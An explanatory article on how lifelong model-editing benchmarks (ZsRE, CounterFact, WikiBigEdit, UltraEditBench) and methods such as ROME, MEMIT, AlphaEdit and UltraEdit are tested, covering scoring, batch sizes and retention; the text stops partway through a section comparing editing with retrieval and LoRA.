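# How lifelong model-editing benchmarks measure success and what they omit

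## What lifelong editing is and what a benchmark has to show

Lifelong model editing means correcting individual facts in a trained language model, one after another, without retraining it. Researchers judge editing methods with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of corrections paired with test questions.

People edit models because retraining costs too much to repeat every time a fact changes. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites Meta's LLaMA, which took 21 days to train on 2,048 A100 processors and cost over $2.4 million. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson when asked for the British prime minister. An editor (a method for making such corrections) should fix that answer in seconds or minutes and leave the rest of the model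 as it was. Hartvigsen and colleagues define the lifelong version of the task as editing the same model hundreds to thousands of times in a row without losing its original performance or the earlier fixes.

### One edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probability of a two-token answer y to a prompt x is therefore p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁), with another factor for each additional token. The model computes its answers using billions of numerical weights rather than looking up a person's spouse in a table, and most editing methods change some of these weights.

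An edit is a request made up of a prompt and the answer the model should now give. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark called QAEdit from three public question-answering datasets. One of its records has the edit prompt "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target "Horacio Coppola". The record also holds a reworded prompt ("Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?") and an unrelated one ("When was the clock tower built in London?", answer 1859). It names the subject, Grete Stern, because some methods need to be told whom the fact is about.

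ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the easiest of these methods to follow step by step. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence until the model stopped producing the correct answer, then restored single internal states to their original values to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, one group of influential states was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came through the feed-forward modules, the blocks of weights that process each token's internal state separately.

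ROME treats one weight matrix W in such a module as a lookup table. A key vector k\* stands for the subject, here the internal state at the end of "Grete Stern". A numerical search then finds a value vector v\* which, as the module's output, makes "Horacio Coppola" the likely continuation. The last step replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what W returned before. The new matrix sends k\* exactly to v\* and, subject to that, disturbs other keys as little as possible. That is rarely zero, which matters little for one edit and a great deal for a thousand.

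### Three scores

The prompts in the record correspond to the three scores that nearly every editing paper reports.

| Score | Other names | Prompt | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | efficacy, edit success | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generality | generalization, paraphrase score | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | specificity, neighborhood score | When was the clock tower built in London? | the same as before the edit |

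Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" for an average over the edit prompt and its rewordings, which combines reliability and generality, while Hartvigsen and colleagues use it for the edit prompt alone. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines reliability to cover both the current edit and all previous ones. Other papers report performance on previous edits separately, as retention. Comparing two published figures therefore requires checking how each paper defines its measure.

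The record also lacks the reverse question, who Horacio Coppola was married to, so a model loses no points for getting it wrong.

### From one edit to thousands

Lifelong editing, also called sequential editing, applies each edit to the model produced by the previous one. The first edit changes the original model, W₀, into W₁, the second changes W₁ into W₂, and so on. Many methods can also make several edits in one update. The batch size is the number of edits per update, so 10,000 edits at a batch size of 100 means 100 successive changes to the weights. In papers, "batch editing" without further detail often means making all the edits in a single update to the original model, which is a much easier test.

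Wang and colleagues' results show how much easier it is to make one edit than many. They used ROME to edit the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA-2 with questions from ZsRE, a standard dataset. Reliability was 0.85 after one edit, 0.64 after ten, 0.23 after a hundred and 0.01 after a thousand. Locality fell from 0.99 to 0.00 over the same run, meaning that by the end the model was failing the unrelated questions too.

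In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that go wrong in such a run. One is forgetting, where new edits interfere with earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked forgetting over 2,000 single edits to the model GPT-J. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as its successor, MEMIT, and under both methods the model's recall of neighbouring, unedited facts kept getting worse.

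The other is collapse, where the accumulated changes move the model so far from its original state that it can no longer produce useful output. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to overfitting. Each edit shifts the model's internal states slightly away from their original distribution, and the shifts add up until the model can no longer write coherent sentences. It may repeat one word over and over. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "edit collapse" differently, to mean a sharp drop in how well the edits themselves work, which can happen even when the model still writes good English.

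### The methods under test

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new answer. FT-M does this in a single feed-forward layer, with a mask that keeps some tokens out of the training objective, and LoRA trains a small number of parameters instead of the whole model. The usual complaint is that fine-tuning on an edit teaches the exact wording and little more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this, finding that targeted editing carried over to paraphrases much better than constrained fine-tuning when side effects were held roughly equal. But *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) suggests that earlier studies may have used poor settings. On free-text edits, its tuned version of fine-tuning beat the specialised methods in all but one comparison. A weak fine-tuning baseline in a results table may therefore be due more to the settings than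 to fine-tuning itself.

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the hypothesis that particular weights store a fact, and they calculate a change to those weights. ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) presents MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts in one update. AlphaEdit adds a projection step that removes the part of each change that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of Wikipedia facts. This sample stands in for everything the model should keep.

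Tests of AlphaEdit also show that a score at 2,000 edits is weak evidence about performance at 10,000. Fang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit had 98.9% reliability after 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3, using the CounterFact dataset. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 edits with the same dataset and an instruction-tuned version of the model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, though AlphaEdit did much better overall. Writing all 10,000 facts in a single batch still worked.

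Trained editors are small auxiliary networks that learn to produce the weight change for an edit. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, converts the gradient that fine-tuning would use (the direction in which training would push the weights) into a more targeted update. Such a network is trained on one fixed model, but every edit makes the model being edited a little less like the one used in training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the limit for these editors at around 100 edits. Their method, RLEdit, uses reinforcement learning to train the editor over whole sequences of edits, with a reward that also counts how well recent edits have held.

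Added-memory methods store the edits outside the original weights. GRACE keeps a codebook at one layer. If the internal state for a new prompt is close enough to a stored entry, that entry's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. WISE edits a copy of one weight matrix and uses a router to choose between the copy and the original for each prompt.

UltraEdit doesn't need a trained editor, a named subject or a separate memory. For each edit, it takes an internal state and a gradient, rescales them with running statistics over all edits so far, and solves for the weight change in one step. Gu and colleagues report runs of up to 2 million edits. Ma and colleagues found that RLEdit relies on the same rescaling, and that both methods' performance collapses immediately without it.

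### The alternative to editing

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. A search system finds text relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. To correct an answer about who Grete Stern's husband was, someone edits a document that the system searches.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) list several drawbacks of retrieval. The search may return poor or irrelevant passages, the model may fail to separate useful text from noise, and retrieval doesn't give precise control over which information changes inside the model. Gu and colleagues add that retrieved text can conflict with what the weights already encode. These points are fair, though they come from people who develop editing methods. Yang and colleagues excluded approaches that rely on outside information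 from their tests, but acknowledged that these may do better at question answering. A benchmark can rank editors without a retrieval baseline, but it needs one to show that editing was the right choice.

### The steps of a test

A lifelong benchmark has to show that the same model, after the last edit, gives all the new answers, including the earliest ones, even when the questions are reworded. It also has to show that the model's other answers haven't changed and that it is still usable for everything else. An average of the scores is a poor guide because it can make very different models look nearly equal. After 1,000 edits in the LLaMA-2 test by Wang and colleagues, GRACE averaged 0.67 and a mass-editing version of MEMIT averaged 0.65. GRACE scored 0.93 for reliability, 1.00 for locality and only 0.08 for generality, so it answered the exact question but almost no rewording of it. MEMIT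 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 on all three.

The test itself runs in five steps, and each leaves a question open.

1. Choose the edits. The tester picks the records and first runs the unedited model on them, which gives the pre-edit score. This is seldom zero: in the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J already scored 26.4% on 10,000 ZsRE facts. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly. It remains open whether the chosen edits resemble corrections that anyone would actually need.

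2. Apply them in sequence. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, apply edits one by one and test once, at the end. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) applies 10,000 in batches of 100 and then goes back to the earliest ones. How many edits, in what batches, and how often to stop and look are all the tester's decisions, and they can change the result. So can whatever happens after the last edit. Developers routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, and according to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) no earlier work had examined what that does to the edits.

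3. Score the new answers, on the edit prompt and on the rewording. The difficulty is deciding what counts as giving the answer. Many papers use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token, and this is more lenient than letting the model write the answer itself.

4. Score the unrelated answers. A London clock tower has nothing to do with Grete Stern, and a method could pass that question while damaging what the model says about other photographers. The MEMIT paper describes a harder check: after an edit to Michael Jordan's sport, ask about Kobe Bryant's. There is also a choice between requiring the old answer and requiring the right one, and the two differ whenever the unedited model was wrong to begin with.

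5. Check what the records leave out. Jung and colleagues count general capabilities, such as reasoning and following instructions, as a fourth criterion beside the usual three, and *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* runs tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and coding at several points along the sequence. Those tests can catch a collapsing model. Whether an edited model still refuses dangerous requests, or admits when it has no answer, is a separate matter that they do not measure.

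## Choosing the edits: ZsRE, CounterFact, WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench

Most testers take their edits from a ready-made dataset, which for several years meant ZsRE or CounterFact. *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* (2024) describes these two as the most widely used and notes that researchers had evaluated almost every editing method on them. WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench are newer and larger.

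All four benchmarks start from triples, which are facts in three parts (subject, relation, object), such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, holds an enormous number of them. Triples are easy to turn into edits because the subject and relation make the question and the object is the answer. But the benchmarks leave out corrections that don't fit into a triple.

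### ZsRE: borrowed questions

ZsRE stands for zero-shot relation extraction, and it was created for research on extracting facts from text, not for model editing. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing a database query such as spouse(Angela Merkel, ?) with an ordinary question, "Who is Angela Merkel married to?", which a reading-comprehension model could answer from a sentence about her. "Zero-shot" means that the model had not seen the relation in training.

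ZsRE's facts came from WikiReading, an earlier dataset pairing Wikidata facts with Wikipedia articles. For each fact, Levy and colleagues took the first sentence in the article that contained both the subject and the answer. They then paid crowd workers to write questions for whole relations instead of single facts. Each worker saw four sentences with the subject replaced by X and the answer underlined, and had to write a question about X that the underlined words would answer. Other workers tested the questions on new sentences, and the team discarded the questions that failed. This produced 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, at a cost of roughly $1,250. Filling in the names produced more than 30 million examples, so on average about 25,000 examples share the same question wording apart from the name.

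De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) introduced the dataset to model editing in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They edited a model that answers questions "closed-book", from its weights, with no sentence to read, which changed what the data measure. Levy and colleagues had also included over two million questions whose answer was missing from the accompanying sentence, to teach models to recognise when they could not answer. Those examples have no purpose in the closed-book setting.

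An editing record also needs a reworded question, and descriptions of ZsRE disagree about where its paraphrases come from. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, attributes them to people, while *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts* attributes them to back-translation, or translating a sentence into another language and back. Both are partly right. De Cao and colleagues had paraphrases for only about 30% of the data, so they made more by translating questions into German and back. This can produce nearly the same sentence when the translation goes well or a different question when it goes badly, and both outcomes affect generality scores on ZsRE.

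For side effects, De Cao and colleagues proposed comparing the model's answers before and after the edit on a large set of other inputs, potentially the whole test set. That is expensive to repeat for every edit. Mitchell and colleagues used a single randomly sampled input instead, and a single unrelated question is what a ZsRE record now usually holds. Put together from the examples that these papers give, a record looks like this:

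| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit question | Who is Angela Merkel married to? |
| Answer | Joachim Sauer |
| Reworded question | Who did Angela Merkel marry? |
| Unrelated question | What team does Messi play for? |

De Cao and colleagues define the target of an edit as an alternative to the model's current prediction, and that definition doesn't require the alternative to be true. Two papers can both use ZsRE even if the target answers are correct in one and plausible but wrong in the other, so anyone comparing them should check the answer field in the data files.

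The number of records in ZsRE also varies by source. The survey lists 244,173, and Gu and colleagues, who made UltraEdit, count 178,196. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000, which is probably the size of a commonly used test subset. Readers therefore can't tell from "We tested on ZsRE" how many edits the model went through, or which ones.

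ZsRE is good for checking whether a method can write in a large number of simple facts. It is weaker at detecting damage because its unrelated question is far removed from the edit, as the London clock tower was from Grete Stern. It also helps trained editors somewhat. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, MEND trained on all the ZsRE records that were not in the test, so it had seen many questions with the same templates before the first test edit. That is a legitimate way to train it, but the score provides little evidence of how it handles edits written in another style.

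### CounterFact: false on purpose

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper, and every edit in it replaces a true fact with a false one. If the target were true, the model might already assign it a fairly high probability, and a small increase could look like a successful edit. A false target starts out unlikely, so a high score afterwards is better evidence that the edit had an effect. Meng and colleagues wanted to distinguish a superficial change in word choice from a change in the underlying fact that carries over to other contexts.

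According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), they adapted the material from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several wordings for each relation, and from Wikidata. The result was 21,919 records. Each has a request, made up of the subject, the relation, the true answer, the false target and the prompt, plus several kinds of test. An edit to Michael Jordan's sport would have this form:

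| Part of the record | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Request | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", from basketball to tennis |
| Paraphrase prompt | "Michael Jordan is a professional player of" |
| Neighbourhood prompt | "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", which should still give basketball |
| Generation prompt | "Michael Jordan is best known for", which the model continues freely |
| Reference texts | passages about people who do play tennis |

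The neighbourhood prompts are the dataset's most useful contribution. Each record has ten, about other subjects for which the old answer is correct. Meng and colleagues chose them over random questions because the model's internal states for these subjects lie close to its state for the edited subject, so a method that changes a weight matrix is most likely to affect them unintentionally. They found that the neighbourhood prompts separated the methods more clearly than ZsRE's randomly chosen questions did.

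CounterFact's generation prompts test whether an edit holds up in longer text, which a one-word answer can't show. Meng and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand for each relation and sampled ten per record. The edited model continues each prompt, and the tester checks whether the text is fluent and consistent with the new fact. A model may complete "plays the sport of" with "tennis" but still describe Jordan as a basketball player two sentences into a biography. These tests were in CounterFact from the start, so a paper that reports only reliability, generality and locality on it leaves out part of the benchmark.

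CounterFact's false targets cause a problem in a lifelong test because they can contradict related facts. If Jordan plays tennis, for example, the record doesn't explain his years with the Chicago Bulls. One such contradiction is harmless, but if a model reasons worse after 20,000 of them, the editing method, the false content, or both may be responsible, and CounterFact provides no way to tell which. Its prompts are also unfinished statements, which suit a model that continues text, whereas people mostly ask a chat model questions.

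### WikiBigEdit: following Wikidata's changes

Thede and colleagues objected that existing benchmarks were small, synthetic and older than the training data of current models. Their alternative, WikiBigEdit, takes its edits from changes people made to Wikidata. An automatic pipeline builds the benchmark in seven steps.

1. Compare two snapshots. The pipeline downloads a copy of Wikidata and compares it with the previous one. This sorts the triples into those that stayed the same and those that someone changed or added.

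2. Filter the triples. It drops circular facts, names in non-Roman characters, single characters and names of more than about five words. It also drops any subject and relation with more than one object, so that each question has one correct answer.

3. Find a locality question. For each changed fact, the pipeline looks for another with a similar subject and relation but a different object. The answer to that one should not move.

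4. Build two-hop facts. Where the object of one changed triple is the subject of another, the pipeline joins them. The paper's example joins (podcast, named after, iPod) to (iPod, manufacturer, Apple). Only about 3.9% of the changed triples can be combined in this way. Both halves come from the changed set, so the model has received each fact as an edit before it has to combine them.

5. Write the questions. GPT-3.5 turns the edits and locality facts into questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt to guide it. GPT-4o-mini writes the two-hop questions, leaving out the middle term.

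6. Reword them. GPT-4o-mini writes a plain paraphrase of each question and a second version in the voice of a persona: a detective, a casual speaker, a pirate, a philosopher or a caveman.

7. Filter again. The last step checks that the question contains the subject and the relation without giving away the answer, and that the answer contains the right object.

For the podcast example, the questions might run as follows:

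| Field | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Update | What is the podcast named after? | iPod |
| Rephrase | From which product does the podcast take its name? | iPod |
| Persona (pirate) | Arr, what treasure be the podcast named for, matey? | iPod |
| Two-hop | Which company makes the product that the podcast is named after? | Apple |
| Locality | What is Bluetooth named after? | Harald Bluetooth |

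The first version of WikiBigEdit has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time steps, from 1 February to 1 July 2024. The steps range from 26,790 to 121,754 pairs because their timing depended on when Wikidata snapshots were available. They still order the edits by date, whereas testers have to choose their own order for the other three datasets.

Thede and colleagues report that 82% of the items were "unsolved" across the five models they studied, all with 7 or 8 billion weights. But they also report that those models answered 41% to 50% of the update questions correctly before editing. If one model answered half of them correctly, all five can have missed at most half. "Unsolved" may include items that only some of the models missed, or the two figures may use different marking rules. Either way, a new model's accuracy before editing won't necessarily be 18%.

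A "real-world change" in the benchmark can be an old fact that was only recently added to Wikidata. One question asks who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Another asks which continent Krasnodar is in. Terms such as "solar eclipse" are frequent in the batch for 1 to 20 June 2024, which looks more like volunteers filling in a series of entries than like news. Only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%, have a date that would show whether the fact is recent. Many of those dates are from recent years, and the five models did noticeably worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on older ones. So the dataset does contain facts from after the models' training, mixed with much old and obscure material. Accuracy was also lower on names that seldom appear in a large training corpus. For an unknown part of the benchmark, then, editing means adding a fact that the model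 never learned rather than replacing an outdated one.

The persona and two-hop questions test more than ZsRE's paraphrases do. A pirate's phrasing changes the vocabulary and tone, while a plain rewording such as "By whom was the Mona Lisa painted?" changes little. The two-hop questions test whether a model can use a new fact, but Gu and colleagues count only 17,541 of them, about 3.5% of the total. Their quality may also vary. One of the worked examples that Thede and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini is the question "Who owns the instance of Intelligent Land Investments?" with the answer "Entrepreneur". A model could get a question like that wrong without having failed to reason.

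### UltraEditBench: two million records

Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench to test UltraEdit on a longer sequence of edits than any existing dataset allowed. They took triples from Wikidata5M, a knowledge base published in 2021, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question for each, with the triple's object as the answer. The prompt included no worked examples but set limits on length and phrasing to encourage variety. To control quality, they spot-checked random items for accuracy, fluency and a match between question and answer.

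The dataset has 2,008,326 records, each with an edit question, a paraphrase with the same answer and an unrelated question. The edit question always names the subject, as ROME requires, but the other two don't have to. None of the three questions may contain the answer.

The best way to judge the contents is to read some. Gu and colleagues show these edits from a test on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

| Edit question | Target answer |
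|---|---|
| What is the country of citizenship for Olivier Renard? | belgie |
| What type of ecological system does goobang creek belong to? | riverine |
| What type of sport was featured during the 2003 Canadian Open? | indoor tennis |
| What is the place of birth of jyotsna radhakrishnan? | kuwet |

A complete record would add a rewording of the first question, such as "Of which country is Olivier Renard a citizen?", and an unrelated question, perhaps about a river in Wales. The target "belgie" is the Dutch name for Belgium without its accent, and "kuwet" is a variant spelling of Kuwait. These forms probably come from the knowledge base's lists of alternative names. Exact matching marks "Belgium" wrong and "belgie" right, so an edit can succeed by making the answer worse for an English-speaking user. The spot checks, whose size is unstated, don't establish how common this is across two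 million records.

According to the published statistics, people make up 45% of the dataset's records and organisations 13%, while technology accounts for 0.25% and politics for 0.05%. Another 30% fall under "others". Fewer than a third of the subject names are English. Most answers are short, with 88% having a length of three or less, presumably in words, and the longest listed having a length of ten. The dataset is large because it contains many similar biographical and geographical facts, and the range of corrections grows much more slowly than the number of records.

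The dataset's size also affects the unrelated questions, because a question unrelated to its own record can still be close to one of the other two million. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 27% on the unrelated questions before any edits and 78% after two million UltraEdit edits. A score that measures undisturbed knowledge shouldn't rise that much. Either the edits supplied some of the answers, or they taught the model the dataset's style of answering. Either way, the questions are less independent of the edits than the label "unrelated" implies.

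### Why UltraEdit's tests left out CounterFact

Gu and colleagues excluded CounterFact, QAEdit and two other datasets because they considered them too small for large-scale lifelong editing. CounterFact has 21,919 records, enough for the 20,000 edits they used in most comparisons between methods. But they also trained RLEdit and WISE on as many records as they edited, which raises the requirement to 40,000 records. Their longest UltraEdit runs used 100,000 edits on ZsRE, about 500,000 on WikiBigEdit and 2 million on UltraEditBench, all far more than CounterFact can supply.

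That reason justifies leaving CounterFact out of the long runs, but it is a weaker reason for leaving it out altogether. Gu and colleagues included UnKE, a set of 1,000 long-text edits, to cover a different kind of content, and they could have included CounterFact in a similar way. Its ten neighbourhood prompts per record test for a kind of damage that the single unrelated question in UltraEditBench was not designed to find. For example, a method that still works after two million edits may confuse Kobe Bryant with Michael Jordan, and a short CounterFact run would test for this with little compute.

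### What each choice costs

False and true targets test different kinds of change. CounterFact edits replace a fact the model has learned with a false one, which is harder than adding a little-known fact but easier to measure. WikiBigEdit and UltraEditBench mostly supply true statements about little-known subjects, for which the model has a weak association or none. Updating the name of a well-known office-holder is different again, because it replaces a strong association with a true one. None of the four datasets focuses on this case. WikiBigEdit is the most likely to contain examples, but the tester would have to pick them out.

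The age of the facts also matters, because a model may already have seen them in training. ZsRE's facts date from before mid-2017 and UltraEditBench's from a 2021 knowledge base, so every model that Gu and colleagues edited in their main comparison, except perhaps GPT-J, was trained well after the facts were public. When such a model fails before the edit, the cause is the fact's obscurity or an odd spelling of the target. WikiBigEdit had less of this problem in 2024, but a model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have been trained on the facts in its first version. The remedy is to run the pipeline on newer snapshots, as Thede and colleagues designed it to be used, instead of treating the 2024 file as new.

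Machine-written questions made the two large datasets affordable. Crowd workers could not have written two million questions individually, and Levy and colleagues' templates repeat the same wording thousands of times. But machine writing can spread errors at the same scale, and the rewordings may resemble each other because one model often writes both versions. Reading a random hundred records before a run takes about an hour and would catch errors such as "belgie".

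All four benchmarks are restricted to short entity answers. A new dosage guideline with its exceptions, a corrected explanation or a changed procedure in a software library can't be reduced to a subject, a relation and a name. Neither can a fact that has stopped being true with nothing to replace it, because an edit needs a new answer. Facts with several correct answers are also poorly covered. In Levy and colleagues' data, Steve Jobs is a businessman, an inventor and an industrial designer, and WikiBigEdit's filter would remove him because he has more than one occupation.

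In *UNIEDIT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to widen the range of tests while still building edits from triples. The dataset has 311,000 records from 25 subject areas, from the natural sciences to the humanities. They sampled Wikidata separately for each area, lowering the chance of picking entities similar to those already chosen. They then followed links from each edited triple to neighbouring facts. A chain that contains the whole edited triple becomes a generality question, and one that contains only part of it, or none, becomes a locality question. This yields cases that the four datasets above lack or barely cover: the reversed question (who was Horacio Coppola married to?), the subject under another name, and relations with several answers, where adding one may make the model forget the rest. Some questions combine several of these. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text, and automatic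 checks and human evaluation followed. UniEdit is better for finding out how far an edit spreads, but it has fewer records than WikiBigEdit, no time steps and the same short factual answers.

A reasonable lifelong test would use WikiBigEdit for the main run, on fresh snapshots if possible, and a few thousand CounterFact edits as a separate check for spillover. UltraEditBench is worth its size only for testing whether a method still works beyond half a million edits.

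| | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of facts | Wikidata, through WikiReading | ParaRel and Wikidata | changes between Wikidata snapshots | Wikidata5M |
| Size | 178,196 or 244,173, depending on the version; often a small subset | 21,919 records | 506,035 question-answer pairs | 2,008,326 records |
| Target answers | true or merely different, depending on the version | false by design | taken from current Wikidata | taken from the knowledge base, some in odd spellings |
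| Age of facts | before mid-2017 | before 2022 | added or changed February to July 2024, many of them older | 2021 or earlier |
| Who wrote the questions | crowd workers, as templates | adapted templates and hand-written prompts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
| Rewordings | human templates and back-translation | paraphrase prompts | plain paraphrase and persona | one paraphrase |
| Test for side effects | one random question | ten prompts about similar subjects | one question with a similar subject and relation | one unrelated question |
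| Further tests | none | free-text generation | two-hop questions, for a small share | none |
| Best suited to | comparison with older papers | spillover to similar subjects | long runs in a realistic order | runs beyond 500,000 edits |
| Main weakness | side-effect test too easy | too small for long runs, and fills the model with falsehoods | mixes new facts with old, obscure ones | narrow range of facts, lightly checked |

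## Applying the edits in sequence and deciding when to test

Once the tester has chosen the edits, the next decision is how to feed them to the model. Thede and colleagues use a notation that fits almost any lifelong test. The tester sorts the edits into batches U₁, U₂, …, U_B and starts from the unedited model f₀. The editor then works through the batches in turn:

f₁ = Edit(f₀, U₁), f₂ = Edit(f₁, U₂), …, f_B = Edit(f_{B−1}, U_B)

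Here f stands for the whole system that answers questions, including any added memory, because some methods don't change the original weights. With T edits in batches of n, the system goes through B = T/n updates. Papers usually emphasize T, but B matters just as much.

### The same facts in fewer updates

HiEdit is a trained editor that builds on RLEdit and picks different layers to change for each edit. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on 8,000 edits applied one at a time. They call this setup more practical and more challenging than those in earlier research, which split the same number of edits into 400 batches of 20 or 80 batches of 100.

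| Setup | Edits per update | Updates in total | Later updates that the first edit has to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 × 1 | 1 | 8,000 | 7,999 |
| 400 × 20 | 20 | 400 | 399 |
| 80 × 100 | 100 | 80 | 79 |

Wang and colleagues' main comparison uses only single edits, but Gu and colleagues tested some of the same methods on 20,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100. Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B, and Gu and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version. The two unedited models score almost the same on ZsRE, at 36.6% and 36.8%, so a rough comparison of the two papers' results is reasonable.

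| Method | Reliability after 8,000 single edits (Wang and colleagues) | Reliability after 20,000 edits in batches of 100 (Gu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2% | 74.3% |
| RLEdit | 81.4% | 91.3% |

AlphaEdit did far better with two and a half times as many edits, probably because they were grouped into 200 updates instead of 8,000. RLEdit lost only ten points in the harder setup with 8,000 updates. Someone who needs to make corrections as they arrive would learn little about AlphaEdit from the right-hand column.

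The best batch size also depends on the method. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, while the fine-tuning method FT-M did best with one edit at a time. MEMIT probably benefits from a single batch because it solves for all the facts together and can find a weight change that suits them all. When the facts arrive separately, each solution can disturb the earlier ones. FT-M doesn't solve for the facts jointly, and training on many at once may force it to compromise between them.

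Using one batch size for every method favours some of them. Letting each method use the size it works best with isn't entirely fair either, since a correction in a batch of 100 has to wait for 99 others. The batch size should depend on the application. A company that updates its model once a month can use large batches, while one that has to correct a false statement about a living person the same day needs results for single edits.

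### Number and order of edits

A single figure at the end of a run can't show whether a method has levelled off or is about to fail. Wang and colleagues repeated their ZsRE comparison at 2,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 20,000 edits. AlphaEdit had declined sharply by 8,000, which a test at only 2,000 edits would have missed. A few intermediate measurements take little compute compared with the editing itself.

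The order of edits has attracted less attention. WikiBigEdit orders its edits by date, at least across its eight time steps, whereas Wang and colleagues drew their 8,000 records at random. A dated sequence is more realistic, but a fact may change twice in it. The second answer should then replace the first, and a tester who still expects the first will count a correct update as forgetting. A random order avoids clusters of similar edits, and those clusters may be what makes a real sequence difficult. Running the same edits in two or three shuffled orders would show how much a score depends on the order.

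### Testing at once, at the end or repeatedly

Let A(b, k) be the share of edits in batch b that the model answers correctly after update k. A tester can measure it at three points.

- Immediately: ask about each batch just after applying it, and average A(1, 1), A(2, 2) and so on up to A(B, B).
- At the end: ask the final model about every batch, and average A(1, B), A(2, B) and so on up to A(B, B).
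- Repeatedly: follow the same early batch through A(1, 1), A(1, 2), A(1, 3) and so on.

Suppose five batches of 20 edits each score 100% when applied, and every later batch destroys half of what is left of the earlier ones. Testing each batch immediately after it is applied gives 100%. Testing the final model, which is the one people would use, gives 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% on the five batches, an average of 39%.

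Yang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, with five batches of 20 edits, and found that the model lost edits from the early batches as they applied later ones, even with only 100 edits in total. After 1,000 edits, with answers scored as in ordinary use, the methods they tested had an average success rate of about 10%.

Gu and colleagues test once, after the last update, on every edit in the run. The resulting score is the right headline figure, but it doesn't show whether a failed edit never worked or worked at first and was later lost. It also doesn't show where in the sequence the failures fall. If a method scores 88% on 100,000 edits, the misses may be spread evenly or may include most of the first 12,000 edits.

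HiEdit adds a retention score to catch this. The score averages reliability and generality over the earliest edits, which are the first 500 in its retention experiments. After 8,000 single ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, RLEdit averaged 80% on those two measures over the whole sequence but 71% on the earliest edits. HiEdit averaged 81% and 75%. The gap was much wider for AlphaEdit on CounterFact, at 70% and 47%.

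Retention scores also need a pre-edit score for comparison. The unedited model already got 38% on the earliest ZsRE edits, so RLEdit's 71% is a gain of 33 points. A method that forgot every edit without otherwise damaging the model would still score 38%.

Testing all earlier edits after every update soon becomes impractical, since 8,000 single edits would require about 32 million questions. Asking about the first 500 edits at ten points in the run requires 5,000 questions, and asking the same number about randomly chosen edits would show whether the early ones are unusual.

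### Editing, retrieval and LoRA on WikiBigEdit

Thede and colleagues used WikiBigEdit to compare editing methods with two simpler ways of updating a model. They tested ROME, a corrected version called R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE. On LLaMA-2-7B, the first three lost accuracy within a few hundred updates, and the model collapsed. WISE took in new facts for longer, but its accuracy fell steadily and was back to the pre-edit level within 10,000 edits, though the model was still usable.

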